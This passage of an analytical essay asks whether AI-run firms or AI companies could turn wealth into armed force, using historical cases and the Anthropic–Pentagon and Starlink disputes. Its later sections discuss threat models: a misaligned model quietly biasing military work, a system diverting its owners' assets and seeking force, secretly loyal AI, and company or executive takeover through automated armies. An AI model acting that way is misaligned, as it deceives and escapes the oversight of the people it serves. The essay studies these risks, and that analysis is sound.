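If the White House did give the order, Starshield fits a pattern that Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for money and information tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each new user wants to join where the others already are. Companies usually build these hubs for profit or efficiency, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to spy (the panopticon effect) or to shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

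SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and on the orders of the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. SWIFT had resisted political uses of its network, and it gained nothing from disconnecting the banks.

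Farrell and Newman argue that, besides jurisdiction, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give companies orders and check that they obey. Every use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build a way around it, as Emerson would expect.

This changes who benefits from premise 4. If a government can direct a company that runs a hub, much of the company's apparent power over every army that uses it belongs to the government. According to Reuters' sources, SpaceX's satellites gave the White House leverage over Ukraine's army, and Musk was only the contractor. A company can keep that power for itself when its own government is indifferent or on its side. Segal thinks AI companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

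An army outside the United States that relied on Claude would have to worry that either Anthropic or the US government could cut off its access. In June 2026, the government forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. The Pentagon has to worry only about the company, which it can punish. Depending on such a supplier is therefore much more dangerous for Ukraine than for the United States.

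### A veto and a command

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Lin found that the company was trying to keep two limits in a contract, and "veto" is too strong a word for that. Michael said Anthropic's leaders went further in a December 2025 meeting and told the Pentagon it would have to phone for permission if it needed an exception. That would have given Anthropic a veto, but only over operations that fell under the two prohibitions and needed Claude.

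In 2022, Ukraine asked Musk to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused. He could deny Ukraine's navy that attack, but Ukrainian officers still chose their targets and could use weapons that did not need Starlink. Withholding a service can make some places harder for an army to reach, but it does not give the supplier a commander's power to send soldiers somewhere and usually have them go.

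If every operation needed the same system, its supplier could veto any operation it disliked, which would give it something like command of the war. No supplier in these cases comes close to that. The Pentagon could use other models, and Ukraine kept fighting under the cap, though with heavier losses.

It is even harder for a supplier to gain the other half of premise 4, safety from armed force, by withholding its product. Withholding works best against complicated operations far away, such as an air campaign, which Palantir might be able to ruin by withdrawing Maven. But a company has more to fear from simple operations at home. A government that wanted to arrest Palantir's executives would send a few police officers, who don't need targeting software.

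People made the decisions in both disputes. Amodei and his colleagues set Anthropic's limits, Trump and Hegseth retaliated, and an official or somebody at SpaceX presumably capped the speed of Ukraine's drones. Nobody has suggested that an AI system made any of these decisions. The disputes are therefore evidence about the power of owners and states, and they provide little direct evidence about AI systems that act for themselves.

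The judges in Washington did raise a possibility closer to that case. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work the way the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). A model can refuse a task without anyone at the company deciding at that moment that it should. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals came with no demand, so they were a fault and not leverage, but a refusal during a battle would harm a commander just as much either way.

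Like a model running the port, a misaligned model inside a system like Maven would do better to bias its work quietly than to refuse it. The Pentagon's remedy against Anthropic might not work in this case. Its contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI protect the military if one company refuses to cooperate, but they guard against a model's hidden aims only if the other companies' models don't share those aims and somebody notices that the work is bad.

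## Wealth and armed force in history

People who doubt premise 4, that wealth brings armed force or safety from it, usually argue from history. Bankers and merchants often had more ready money than the kings they dealt with, but the kings had the soldiers when they quarrelled. On this view, an AI-run firm could manage half the economy and be no safer from armed force than a medieval bank was.

But the East India Company, a London trading firm, came to rule much of India with its own army. Any account of how wealth relates to force has to explain both the Company and the bankers.

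### Why rulers and merchants needed each other

Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) traces a thousand years of dealings between rulers who had soldiers and cities that had money. Rulers in regions with few cities, such as Russia, took men and grain from the countryside by force. In regions with many rich cities, such as northern Italy, merchants often ran the government and hired soldiers for wars. France and England combined the two methods, which Tilly calls capitalized coercion. *Millennium of European State Formation* describes the resulting territorial states as more efficient, and says they put their cities' capital to productive use instead of only extracting it.

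States that had both rich cities and a large peasant population eventually prevailed, largely because war became more expensive. From the sixteenth century, armies grew far beyond what a city could raise from its own population, and hired troops might leave for better pay or turn on their employer. A ruler with many peasants and no rich cities could fill the ranks but struggled to buy guns and bread for a long campaign. A state with both could tax trade, borrow against future taxes and keep its army in the field for years.

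Rulers and merchants depended on each other. First Things' *State and City* quotes Tilly as saying that each became "at once indispensable and insufferable to the other". Merchants wanted protection, but they feared that rulers would interfere with their business and spend their money on war. In an earlier paper, Tilly argued that rulers at war ended up promoting capital accumulation by people who could help them borrow and buy, though the rulers did not intend to build national states.

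The simplest form of the historical objection ignores this dependence, since a king who robs his bankers has to find new ones. A critique on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, also argues that Tilly overestimated the coercive power of early modern rulers and underestimated problems of coordination. An order to seize a merchant's goods achieves little if the local nobleman who should carry it out prefers to protect the merchant. These limits on royal power still did not put bankers in command of the king's army.

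### How the rich came to disarm

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters examines the same relationship from the perspective of the rich. He defines oligarchs as people with enough wealth to use it to defend their fortunes. In the chapter *Ruling Oligarchies*, he writes that threats could come from the poor, other oligarchs, or a ruler or state above them.

Winters distinguishes four types of oligarchy, according to a review in La Vie des idées. Warring oligarchs, such as medieval barons, defend their property with their own men. Ruling oligarchs, such as the senators of the Roman Republic, govern together and try to keep any one of them from taking over. In a sultanistic oligarchy, a single ruler, such as Suharto of Indonesia, controls the rest through force and rewards. In a civil oligarchy, the law protects wealth, and Winters classifies the United States as this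 type. Winters's chapter *Civil Oligarchies* adds that oligarchs in civil oligarchies are fully disarmed and, if they hold office, do not hold it as oligarchs.

In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), Winters describes the disarmament of the rich as an exchange. For most of history, rich people had only a claim to their property and had to spend some of their wealth on castles and militias to defend it. The modern state turned that claim into a right, which protects them from the poor, each other and the state itself, and in return they gave up their arms. Where a state fails to protect property, wealthy people arm themselves again or hire militias.

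In France before the Revolution, the law itself often converted wealth into power. Claassen's *Property and Political Power* draws on the historian Rafe Blaufarb's account of this system. Lords had civil and criminal jurisdiction over the people on their land. The monarchy, short of money, sold posts in the courts, the bureaucracy and the army, which buyers could resell or include in a dowry. In August 1789 the revolutionary assembly set out to separate property from public power. Buying a data centre today does not give the owner judicial or military authority.

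Rich people today therefore have the safety from force that premise 4 describes, but because the state provides it, they can depend on it less in a quarrel with the state. They can still resist the state without weapons. Winters gives the example of the American income tax, whose top rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. By 1921, people with incomes above $1 million were filing returns at a tenth of the 1916 rate, and Congress cut taxes on the rich in 1921, 1924 and 1926. Filings fell partly because a recession left fewer people with such incomes, but Winters also describes widespread avoidance and evasion, which the government found too costly to pursue.

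The review in La Vie des idées objects that Winters assumes without proof that armed oligarchs wanted power to protect their wealth, when they may have wanted wealth to keep power. This affects how far his theory applies to AI, because secure property would satisfy someone who wanted only to stay rich, but not someone who wanted to rule.

### The bankers of Edward III

The Bardi and the Peruzzi of Florence were the largest merchant banks of medieval Europe. In 1329 the Bardi began providing £20 a day for the household of Edward III of England, and their loans grew much larger when he went to war with France in 1337. Russell (1918), in *The societies of the Bardi and the Peruzzi*, calculates that the two banks lent Edward at least £359,600 in all.

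In return, the king let them export wool and protected them from his own subjects, many of whom disliked foreign merchants. When he ordered the arrest of foreign merchants in 1337, he exempted these two firms. He usually promised to repay them from customs duties or other taxes, sometimes only if they lent him more. A bank that stopped lending risked losing its privileges as well as the money he already owed it.

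The banks themselves seem to have asked for an audit, hoping to get paid. Edward appointed commissioners in 1342, and over the next three years several of the bankers were imprisoned in London. He demanded a large sum from the banks while admitting that he owed them more than they owed him. In April 1345, royal records put the Bardi's account at £50,493 for the period from December 1338 to July 1340. The only payment towards it Russell could find was £150, in 1347. The Peruzzi received £6,475. In 1391 the Crown released the Bardi from anything they still owed it.

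The banks had failed by 1345, and most historians have blamed Edward. The Florentine chronicler Giovanni Villani put his debts at 900,000 gold florins to the Bardi and 600,000 to the Peruzzi. But Edwin Hunt argues in *A New Look at the Dealings of the Bardi and Peruzzi* that the firms never had the resources to lend so much. He calculates that the Peruzzi's profits averaged about 13,000 florins a year between 1300 and 1324. At that rate, they would have needed about 46 years to earn the sum Villani says Edward owed them.

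Banks also lend their depositors' money, so comparing the loans with profits cannot settle the matter. However, some of the loans were the same money lent again. At least twice, Edward told his collectors to repay the Bardi promptly because they had promised to lend him the money again. If a bank lends £10,000, gets it back and repeats this four times, the records show £50,000 of loans, though the bank never had more than £10,000 at risk. Hunt also suggests ways the banks could have recovered money without it appearing in the government's ledgers.

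They had other losses too. The king of France arrested their agents in 1337 and released them in exchange for huge loans. Depositors in the kingdom of Naples rushed to withdraw their money in 1341, and a Florentine crowd burned the Bardi's palaces in 1343.

Hunt's argument casts doubt on whether Edward ruined the banks, but he could still refuse to pay them. He never formally repudiated the debts, but his commissioners reduced them and he left most of the remainder unpaid. The bankers' main threat was to stop lending, and this threat weakened as Edward found English merchants to lend to him instead. He won the battle of Crécy in 1346, the year after the Bardi failed.

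Ruining a lender could still be expensive for a king. Edward III's grandfather, Edward I, could probably borrow at about 15% a year before he broke with the Ricciardi bank of Lucca in 1294, according to VoxEU's *The Ricciardi and Edward I*, and credit cost him much more afterwards. Del Punta (2019), in *Italian Firms in Late Medieval England and their Bankruptcy*, suggests that the Ricciardi's collapse might count as the first international financial crisis. Yet other Italian firms later lent to Edward I's son and grandson. They would have had more leverage if they had all refused to lend until the Crown paid its old debts.

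### The auction of the Roman Empire

In AD 193 a rich senator, Didius Julianus, tried to buy command of soldiers directly. On 28 March, members of the Praetorian Guard, the imperial bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax 87 days into his reign. The senator Cassius Dio, who was in Rome at the time, describes what followed as an auction. Pertinax's father-in-law bid from inside the Guard's camp and Julianus from outside, while soldiers carried the offers between them. The father-in-law reached 20,000 sesterces for each man. Julianus raised this by 5,000 in a single bid, and the soldiers let him in.

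Didius Julianus had promised each soldier of the Praetorian Guard about six years' pay. Historians disagree about the size of the Guard, but 5,000 to 10,000 men would have been owed a total of 125 to 250 million sesterces. The Senate confirmed him as emperor because the Guard was the only large armed force nearby.

The Praetorian Guard was a small part of the Roman army, which had more than 300,000 men. Three generals on the frontiers refused to accept Julianus as emperor. The nearest, Septimius Severus, had the support of the armies on the Danube and the Rhine, and he marched on Rome. The Guard had little wish to fight frontier legions. Severus wrote to the guardsmen that they would come to no harm if they handed over Pertinax's murderers, and they did. The Senate then sentenced Julianus to death, and a soldier killed him in the palace at the start of June, about nine weeks after he had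 bought the throne at the Guard's auction. Severus later called the guardsmen to a parade without their weapons, surrounded them and dismissed them all. He filled the Guard with men from his own legions.

Julianus's payment to the guard was not unusual. Marcus Aurelius had given each guardsman 20,000 sesterces in 161 and reigned for 19 years. But Marcus was the previous emperor's chosen heir, and the legions accepted him. Julianus had only a bargain with the guard, which had no reason to keep it once a stronger army offered better terms.

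Severus still thought money mattered. Dio reports that Severus, on his deathbed, advised his sons to agree with each other, enrich the soldiers and despise everyone else. Severus could follow this advice more safely than Julianus because his soldiers already obeyed him.

### Florence under the Medici

The Medici came closer to lasting power, and for sixty years they rarely needed to use force themselves. Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family's bank, returned from exile in 1434 and dominated Florence until he died thirty years later, though he held the city's highest office for a total of six months in that time. Florence chose its officials by drawing names from bags, and Cosimo's supporters controlled which names went in.

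John Padgett and Christopher Ansell explained how Cosimo de' Medici built his following in Florence in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* (1993). They mapped marriages, loans, business partnerships and other ties among the city's leading families. The Medici married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families in their own part. Their supporters had few ties to one another, so they could coordinate only through the Medici. Their rivals, led by the Albizzi family, had intermarried so much that they had many leaders of similar standing and none whom they would all follow.

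This difference mattered when the two sides came close to fighting in September 1434. Rinaldo degli Albizzi asked his allies to bring armed men and seize the government's palace. Some hesitated, and one of the richest, Palla Strozzi, arrived with a couple of servants and then went home. The Medici's supporters gathered quickly. The Albizzi's allies had plenty of money, but they could not get enough armed men to the square on the same day.

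The Medici spent heavily to stay in control of Florence. Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo recorded that the family had spent 663,755 florins on buildings, charity and taxes between 1434 and 1471. The Medici also relied on other people's soldiers. Cosimo had helped to finance Francesco Sforza, a mercenary captain who made himself duke of Milan in 1450. When opponents challenged the family's hold on elections in 1458, and again in 1466, the prospect of help from Milan's troops strengthened its position.

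The arrangement failed in 1494, when Charles VIII of France invaded Italy with an army far larger than Florence could raise. Milan's ruler now supported him. Lorenzo's son Piero went to the French camp and surrendered the city's main fortresses without asking the government. When he came back, officials shut him out of the palace, a crowd turned on him, and he fled. The family's bank, which had been failing for years, collapsed.

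The Medici returned with the help of foreign armies. Spanish troops brought them back in 1512. After the city expelled them again, the Medici pope Clement VII bargained with Emperor Charles V for an army, which starved Florence into surrender in 1530. Alessandro de' Medici became duke in 1532. The family's credit and marriages had won it control of a republic whose citizens mostly obeyed their own laws, but it needed an army to face a foreign one.

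### The East India Company

In 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The Company hired guards for its warehouses, and in the 1740s, while fighting a French rival in southern India, it began turning them into an army. India's Mughal empire was breaking up, and regional rulers were competing for its provinces. In 1757, Robert Clive, one of the Company's officers, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after persuading the ruler's commander to hold back his troops.

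The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, sided with Clive. They had quarrelled with the ruler and joined the plot against him. The alliance gave them armed protection, but it was unreliable. In 1763 a later ruler of Bengal, at war with the Company, had the two heads of the family killed.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Robert Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. That money could pay for more soldiers, who could conquer more territory to tax. In *The Anarchy* (2019), the historian William Dalrymple puts the Company's forces in 1803 at around 200,000 men, twice the size of the British army. Most were Indians who served under British officers.

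So premise 4 held in India, where a company turned commercial wealth into an army and used the army to govern. But the Company never fought the British state. Revenue from Bengal was lower than Clive had predicted, a famine killed a large part of the population in 1770, and by 1772 the Company could not pay its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividends, and in the Regulating Act of 1773 began to supervise its government in India.

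The Company resisted with votes and pamphlets. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill that would have put Parliament's nominees in charge of the Company, but the Company campaigned against it and King George III had it defeated in the Lords. The milder India Act of 1784 let the directors keep their trade and their right to appoint staff, but gave a government board control over war, diplomacy and revenue. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and troops to the Crown.

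The East India Company's army of 200,000 men was of little use in its disputes with the British government. The directors and most of the shareholders lived in Britain, within reach of its courts. The army was about six months away by sea, and the Royal Navy controlled the route. The officers were British subjects with families and pensions at home. In 1859 the Company's former European soldiers protested being transferred to the Crown without their consent, and about 10,000 took their discharge. But they wanted a bonus and a choice about whether to serve, and had no plan to restore the Company.

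Parliament still took 85 years to bring the Company fully under its control. For most of that time the Company went on conquering territory. The people it conquered had no vote in Parliament, so London's power to overrule the Company gave them little protection.

### What separated the cases

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain why their outcomes differed.

| Case | Who paid and commanded the soldiers | Whether the wealth could move | Rival protector | Distance from the sovereign |
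|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and Peruzzi | The banks helped to pay; the king commanded | Yes, until they lent it | None able to make Edward pay | Their London partners were within his reach |
| Didius Julianus | He promised to pay the Guard; rival generals commanded the legions | It no longer mattered | None | He was the sovereign, but Severus was a few weeks' march away |
| Medici | The city hired troops; Milan commanded the most useful ones | The bank's money could, but the family's network could not | Milan, until it sided with France | In practice, Florence had no ruler above it |
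| East India Company | The Company did both | Its goods could, but Bengal's taxes could not | None against Britain | Its army was six months away; its directors were in London |

Whether wealth became military power in these cases seems to have depended most on whether its owner could command soldiers. The Bardi bank and the Roman emperor Didius Julianus both put money into armed force, but neither had soldiers who would keep obeying them when someone stronger opposed them. The East India Company paid, trained and promoted its soldiers for decades, and they conquered much of India for it. But its command depended on British officers, who would probably not have followed it against Britain.

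Movable wealth is harder for a ruler to seize. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in work cited by the La Vie des idées review, argue that it may also make the rich more willing to accept democracy, because voters find it harder to redistribute. But movable wealth does not provide soldiers, and its owners can lose the ability to move it. The Bardi's money was safe from Edward III while it was in Florence, but once they had lent it to him, they could recover it only with his cooperation.

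A rival protector offers the wealthy more protection, but on its own terms. Milan's soldiers helped the Medici only while this served Milan's interests. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers, helped the East India Company defeat one ruler of Bengal, but the Company could not save them from a later one.

Distance made the East India Company's conquests easier, because its officers could start and finish a war before the directors had read about the first battle. But it also separated the directors from the only soldiers who might have defended them. An owner who wanted protection against a government would need armed force nearby, even if the assets were far away.

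### How often wealth loses to force

These cases are famous because they ended dramatically, and bankers whom kings repaid on time are less likely to be remembered, so the cases cannot show how often soldiers defeat wealth. Estimating how often rulers cheated their lenders would require a list of all the large lenders in some period, including those who did well. Even a complete list would leave out people who refused to lend because they expected the king to cheat them. Four cases are also too few to show how much each of the four conditions contributed.

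Philip II of Spain stopped payments to his lenders four times between 1557 and 1596. Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth studied his loan contracts in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014) and found that most of the banking families who lent to him made money overall. The loans paid well in good years, and after each default Philip negotiated a settlement.

When Philip stopped payments in 1575, the Genoese bankers among his lenders retaliated, as Edward's lenders had failed to do, by no longer sending money to his army in the Netherlands. His unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp in November 1576, and he reached a settlement with the bankers the next year. The bankers were only partly responsible for the mutiny, since Philip was short of money for other reasons too, but it shows that lenders who act together can seriously harm an army that depends on them. Even then, the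 bankers only disrupted Philip's command of the soldiers and did not gain command themselves.

The Genoese got a settlement and the Company got an empire, so soldiers do not always defeat wealth. But wealth does not automatically bring command, since Julianus paid a very high price for the Guard and kept it for nine weeks. These cases do not show how likely a future AI-run firm would be to succeed.

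### Where an AI-run firm would stand

On the first condition, an AI-run firm today resembles the Bardi much more than the Company. It may supply an army, but it commands no soldiers, and a rich country would not let it raise a private army. Its managers could pay soldiers to change sides, as Julianus did, but they would then have to keep those soldiers loyal when the rest of the army arrived. This obstacle would weaken if the state needed fewer human soldiers.

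An AI-controlled firm could move only part of its wealth abroad. Someone could copy a model to another country in hours, but the copy would be of little use without chips and electricity, and the data centres would stay where the police could reach them. Governments can also confront large companies without military force, as Russia did with the oil company Yukos and China did with the payments company Ant Group.

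A rival government is easier to imagine as a protector. If it was behind in AI, it might welcome a firm, or a model, that another government had outlawed. The firm's owners could then bargain with their host, as rich exiles have done in the past. Bargaining would be harder for a misaligned system, because the host would have the same reasons to fear it that the first government had. The system would have to be useful enough for the host to take the risk, and the host could still hand it over or shut it down after getting what it wanted.

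Distance would rarely protect such a firm, since its offices and computers would mostly be in countries with working police forces. But a government might still learn of an AI system's deals months late because of their number and complexity, just as Parliament learned of the Company's wars months late because ships were slow. The delay would help the system acquire assets but, as with the Company, would help it much less in keeping them once the government decided to act.

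Under Winters's exchange, the owners of an AI-run firm would also have different incentives from the system that runs it. The owners have enforceable property rights, which they would risk by raising an armed force, so they have good reason to stay disarmed while the state protects them. A misaligned system that had diverted assets from its owners would have no such rights, and courts and police would be a threat to it. Like a rich man before the modern state, it would have to hide its wealth or defend it without the state's help. It would therefore have more reason than its owners to seek armed force, but fewer lawful ways to get it.

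If a state owned the AI systems itself, it would have both soldiers and a source of wealth, like the states that prevailed in Tilly's history. Those states had to bargain with merchants and taxpayers for money, and parliaments gained much of their power through that bargaining. A state funded by its own AI systems, like one funded by oil, could avoid most of it.

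## What changes when soldiers and police can be automated

Edward III, Septimius Severus and the East India Company all needed thousands of men willing to fight for them. Money alone was seldom enough to command these men, because they could desert, mutiny or accept a better offer. If machines did the fighting, whoever controlled them could fight without soldiers' consent, and wealth might turn into armed force more easily than ever before.

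Automating soldiers and police might let a ruler govern with far fewer followers. A company might acquire armed force by supplying the state's machines or building its own. Or the machines might stop obeying anyone. Warnings about automated armies often don't distinguish between these outcomes, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Why the Moscow coup of 1991 failed

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they were holding at his holiday house in Crimea. They included the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, so they formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), Yazov joined mainly to prevent the signing of a new treaty between the Soviet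 republics, which he thought would break up the union. About 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks entered Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, stayed in its parliament building, the White House, and large crowds gathered to protect it. The troops never attacked the building, and by 21 August they were leaving.

The usual explanation for the failure of the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union is that officers refused orders. *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (Golts 2011) repeats the account of Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops. Grachev said that a deputy defence minister ordered him to arrest Yeltsin on the first evening, and that he and all his deputies refused. He said he then phoned the commander of the KGB's special forces, who agreed to refuse as well.

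Grachev's own conduct makes this account hard to accept in full. He attended planning sessions with the KGB before the coup. On 20 August he attended a meeting to plan an assault on the White House, and he later testified that he thought the idea dubious but did not say so. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* reports a version in which Grachev and the head of the air force flatly refused to order the attack, and adds that people found it more credible once both men had received top posts in the defence ministry. But those posts also gave them a reason to encourage the story.

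Only a few units changed sides. Nearly every commander obeyed the order to bring troops into the city but tried to avoid using them against the crowd. Yazov himself halted the troops on the night of 20 August, after hearing how many people were outside the White House. Three civilians died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles, and he withdrew the army the next morning.

Golts doubts that principle had much to do with it, since Soviet troops had fired on demonstrators before. But politicians had blamed the army afterwards. The general who broke up a peaceful demonstration in Tbilisi in 1989, on the Kremlin's orders, became the scapegoat for the deaths. The plotters of 1991 would not put their orders in writing, so commanders expected to take the blame again. They also doubted that the plotters would win. Grachev let both sides think he supported them until he could see who was winning.

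Soldiers can therefore act as a check even if they are not brave or democratic. These officers mostly wanted to protect themselves. Each had a career to lose, might face a court, and had to guess what the others would do. None of these concerns would restrain a machine unless somebody built in a substitute. But automation would not have removed Yazov's reluctance, because he would still have had to decide whether to kill many people and risk a civil war.

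### How machines weaken the check

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. They could overthrow it, or stand by while others did, so it cannot treat them or the part of the population they come from too badly. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. Automation would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance could also let a government detect unrest and stop it early, so citizens would no longer have revolt as a last resort.

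Rulers have long looked for enforcers who would not sympathise with the people they policed. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, says some did this by recruiting police from a different ethnic group, and suggests that autonomous weapons would serve the same purpose on a large scale. The post also links the spread of democracy to gunpowder weapons, which made armies depend on large numbers of ordinary people. That link is loose because, as one commenter objects, pikemen, longbowmen and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe had democratic governments.

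A calculation with invented figures shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey it, and each of them has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

If automation reduces the 20 commanders to three, the chance rises to 73%. If a single AI model runs all 20 units and is as scrupulous as one human commander, the chance is 90%, because copies of one model will usually make the same decision.

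The 12% figure is too low for a real army, because officers watch and telephone each other, so both obedience and refusal spread among them. But if a single model controlled all 20 units and refused unlawful orders 99% of the time, there would be a 99% chance of all the units refusing together, which no officer corps could promise. Whether automation destroys or strengthens the check that refusal provides therefore depends on how the model responds to unlawful orders and who decides that response.

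### How far armed forces had automated by late 2026

No country had replaced most of its soldiers or police with machines by late 2026. The United States still had about 1.3 million troops on active duty. Ukraine relies on drones more than any army did in earlier wars, yet President Zelensky said in early 2025 that its forces numbered 880,000 people.

Weapons have performed narrow tasks autonomously for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a sailor. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban them. Nobody can say exactly how many autonomous weapons exist, partly because people disagree about what the term means (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*).

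Police have automated the use of force less than militaries have. Dallas officers killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives carried by a robot, but they steered it by remote control. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, and reversed the decision a week later after protests.

In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Some in Congress want limits, and Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). A Senate panel gave its approval in July, an early step towards a law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,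 Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

Most of this debate is about mistakes in war. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on experience in an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may choose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That speed threatens accuracy more than it threatens the human check against a coup, because an officer approving targets that quickly could easily miss a wrong address but would notice an order to bomb their own capital.

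Rules written to prevent mistakes may also do little to prevent a coup. Requiring one human to authorise each strike makes someone responsible for it, but a ruler who needs only one willing person can keep looking until he finds one. The Moscow plotters, by contrast, needed many commanders to cooperate, and those commanders did not trust them.

### Rulers who need fewer followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025. It would surpass the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Such AI would add three risk factors. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone they are not supposed to serve. A few people could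 have sole access to the most powerful systems, which would give them an advantage over everyone who might stop them.

A president who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask openly that military robots obey the president, so making them loyal to the president would not require a conspiracy. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson said that current American law might allow the military to program robots this way. It is very hard for a president to get American soldiers' help in seizing power because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, but robots would have whatever loyalties their designers and buyers gave them.

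Davidson expects automation to matter most for what he calls executive coups, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Coups by generals are very rare in established democracies. An executive coup has usually required a broad coalition of supporters, who need some justification for each step and may object to the next one. A leader with capable enough AI could replace these supporters.

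Building robots to refuse unlawful orders could help prevent coups, but armies may not want such robots. Forethought points out that military AI so far only follows instructions, and that human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. To prevent a coup, a robot would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was legal. In a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about the law, it would have to choose between them. A general might reasonably fear that a robot with this much discretion would refuse a lawful order in battle. Governments at war, or under threat of it, might also deploy the robots before anyone had settled when they should refuse orders.

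One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that no number of robots could protect mines and roads from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel the inhabitants. On this view, rulers would still need most people to accept their authority. Another commenter replies that acceptance matters less if robots also do the mining.

The reply shows how automated force depends on an automated economy. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country was doing badly. A dictator with robot police but human workers would have a similar problem, since the police could clear the streets but could not make engineers and doctors work well. If AI did that work too, the dictator could ignore a general strike. So if AI comes to run much of the economy (Premise 1),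 automated force becomes more dangerous, even if the AI systems in the economy never disobey anyone.

### Companies that acquire force

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, is more worried about the leading AI company. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that states will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's AI became much better than everyone else's, only that company could provide this defence.

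Her argument assumes that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have recently been within a few months of each other. At an ordinary pace, a lead of three months is worth three months of progress. If AI made research ten times faster, the same lead would be worth

3 months × 10 = 30 months

of progress at the old pace. The competitors would speed up too, but they would start later, and in the meantime the leader might be far ahead. If progress stays closer to its ordinary pace, the state can buy a nearly equivalent system from someone else, and this part of the argument loses most of its force.

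An AI company with a large enough lead could sell its AI to the army and the police, who would then depend on it completely. If the machines secretly obeyed the company, it would have command of an army. Cotra compares a government run by AI loyal to the company to one staffed entirely by foreign double agents. In 2026, by contrast, the most a supplier such as Anthropic or SpaceX could do was withhold or limit a service.

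It is uncertain whether anyone could hide such a loyalty. Forethought reports that researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but describes the deception as basic and easy to discover. In 2025 it thought that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would be very difficult, since many people would have to be involved. Both obstacles would shrink if AI took over AI development. The state would also need competent inspectors to check what it was buying, and if one company was far ahead, the only ones might work for that company.

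Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra calls this plausible if progress is fast, but it faces a stronger objection, because the company would still have to test its designs and then find the factories, land, materials and electricity to build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, but with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1, but only after manufacturers had scaled up production, and a government could hardly overlook robot factories on that scale. It could send inspectors or police while the private army was still small, whereas the East India Company built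 its army over decades, six months' sail from London.

The objection works less well against a supplier, because the state would pay for the factories itself and be glad to see them finished.

Governments might also act before any company got that far. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch predicts that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch will then have a large say in what the models are trained to do. That would deal with the danger from the company, but it would put the president in control of the most powerful AI, which is what worries Forethought.

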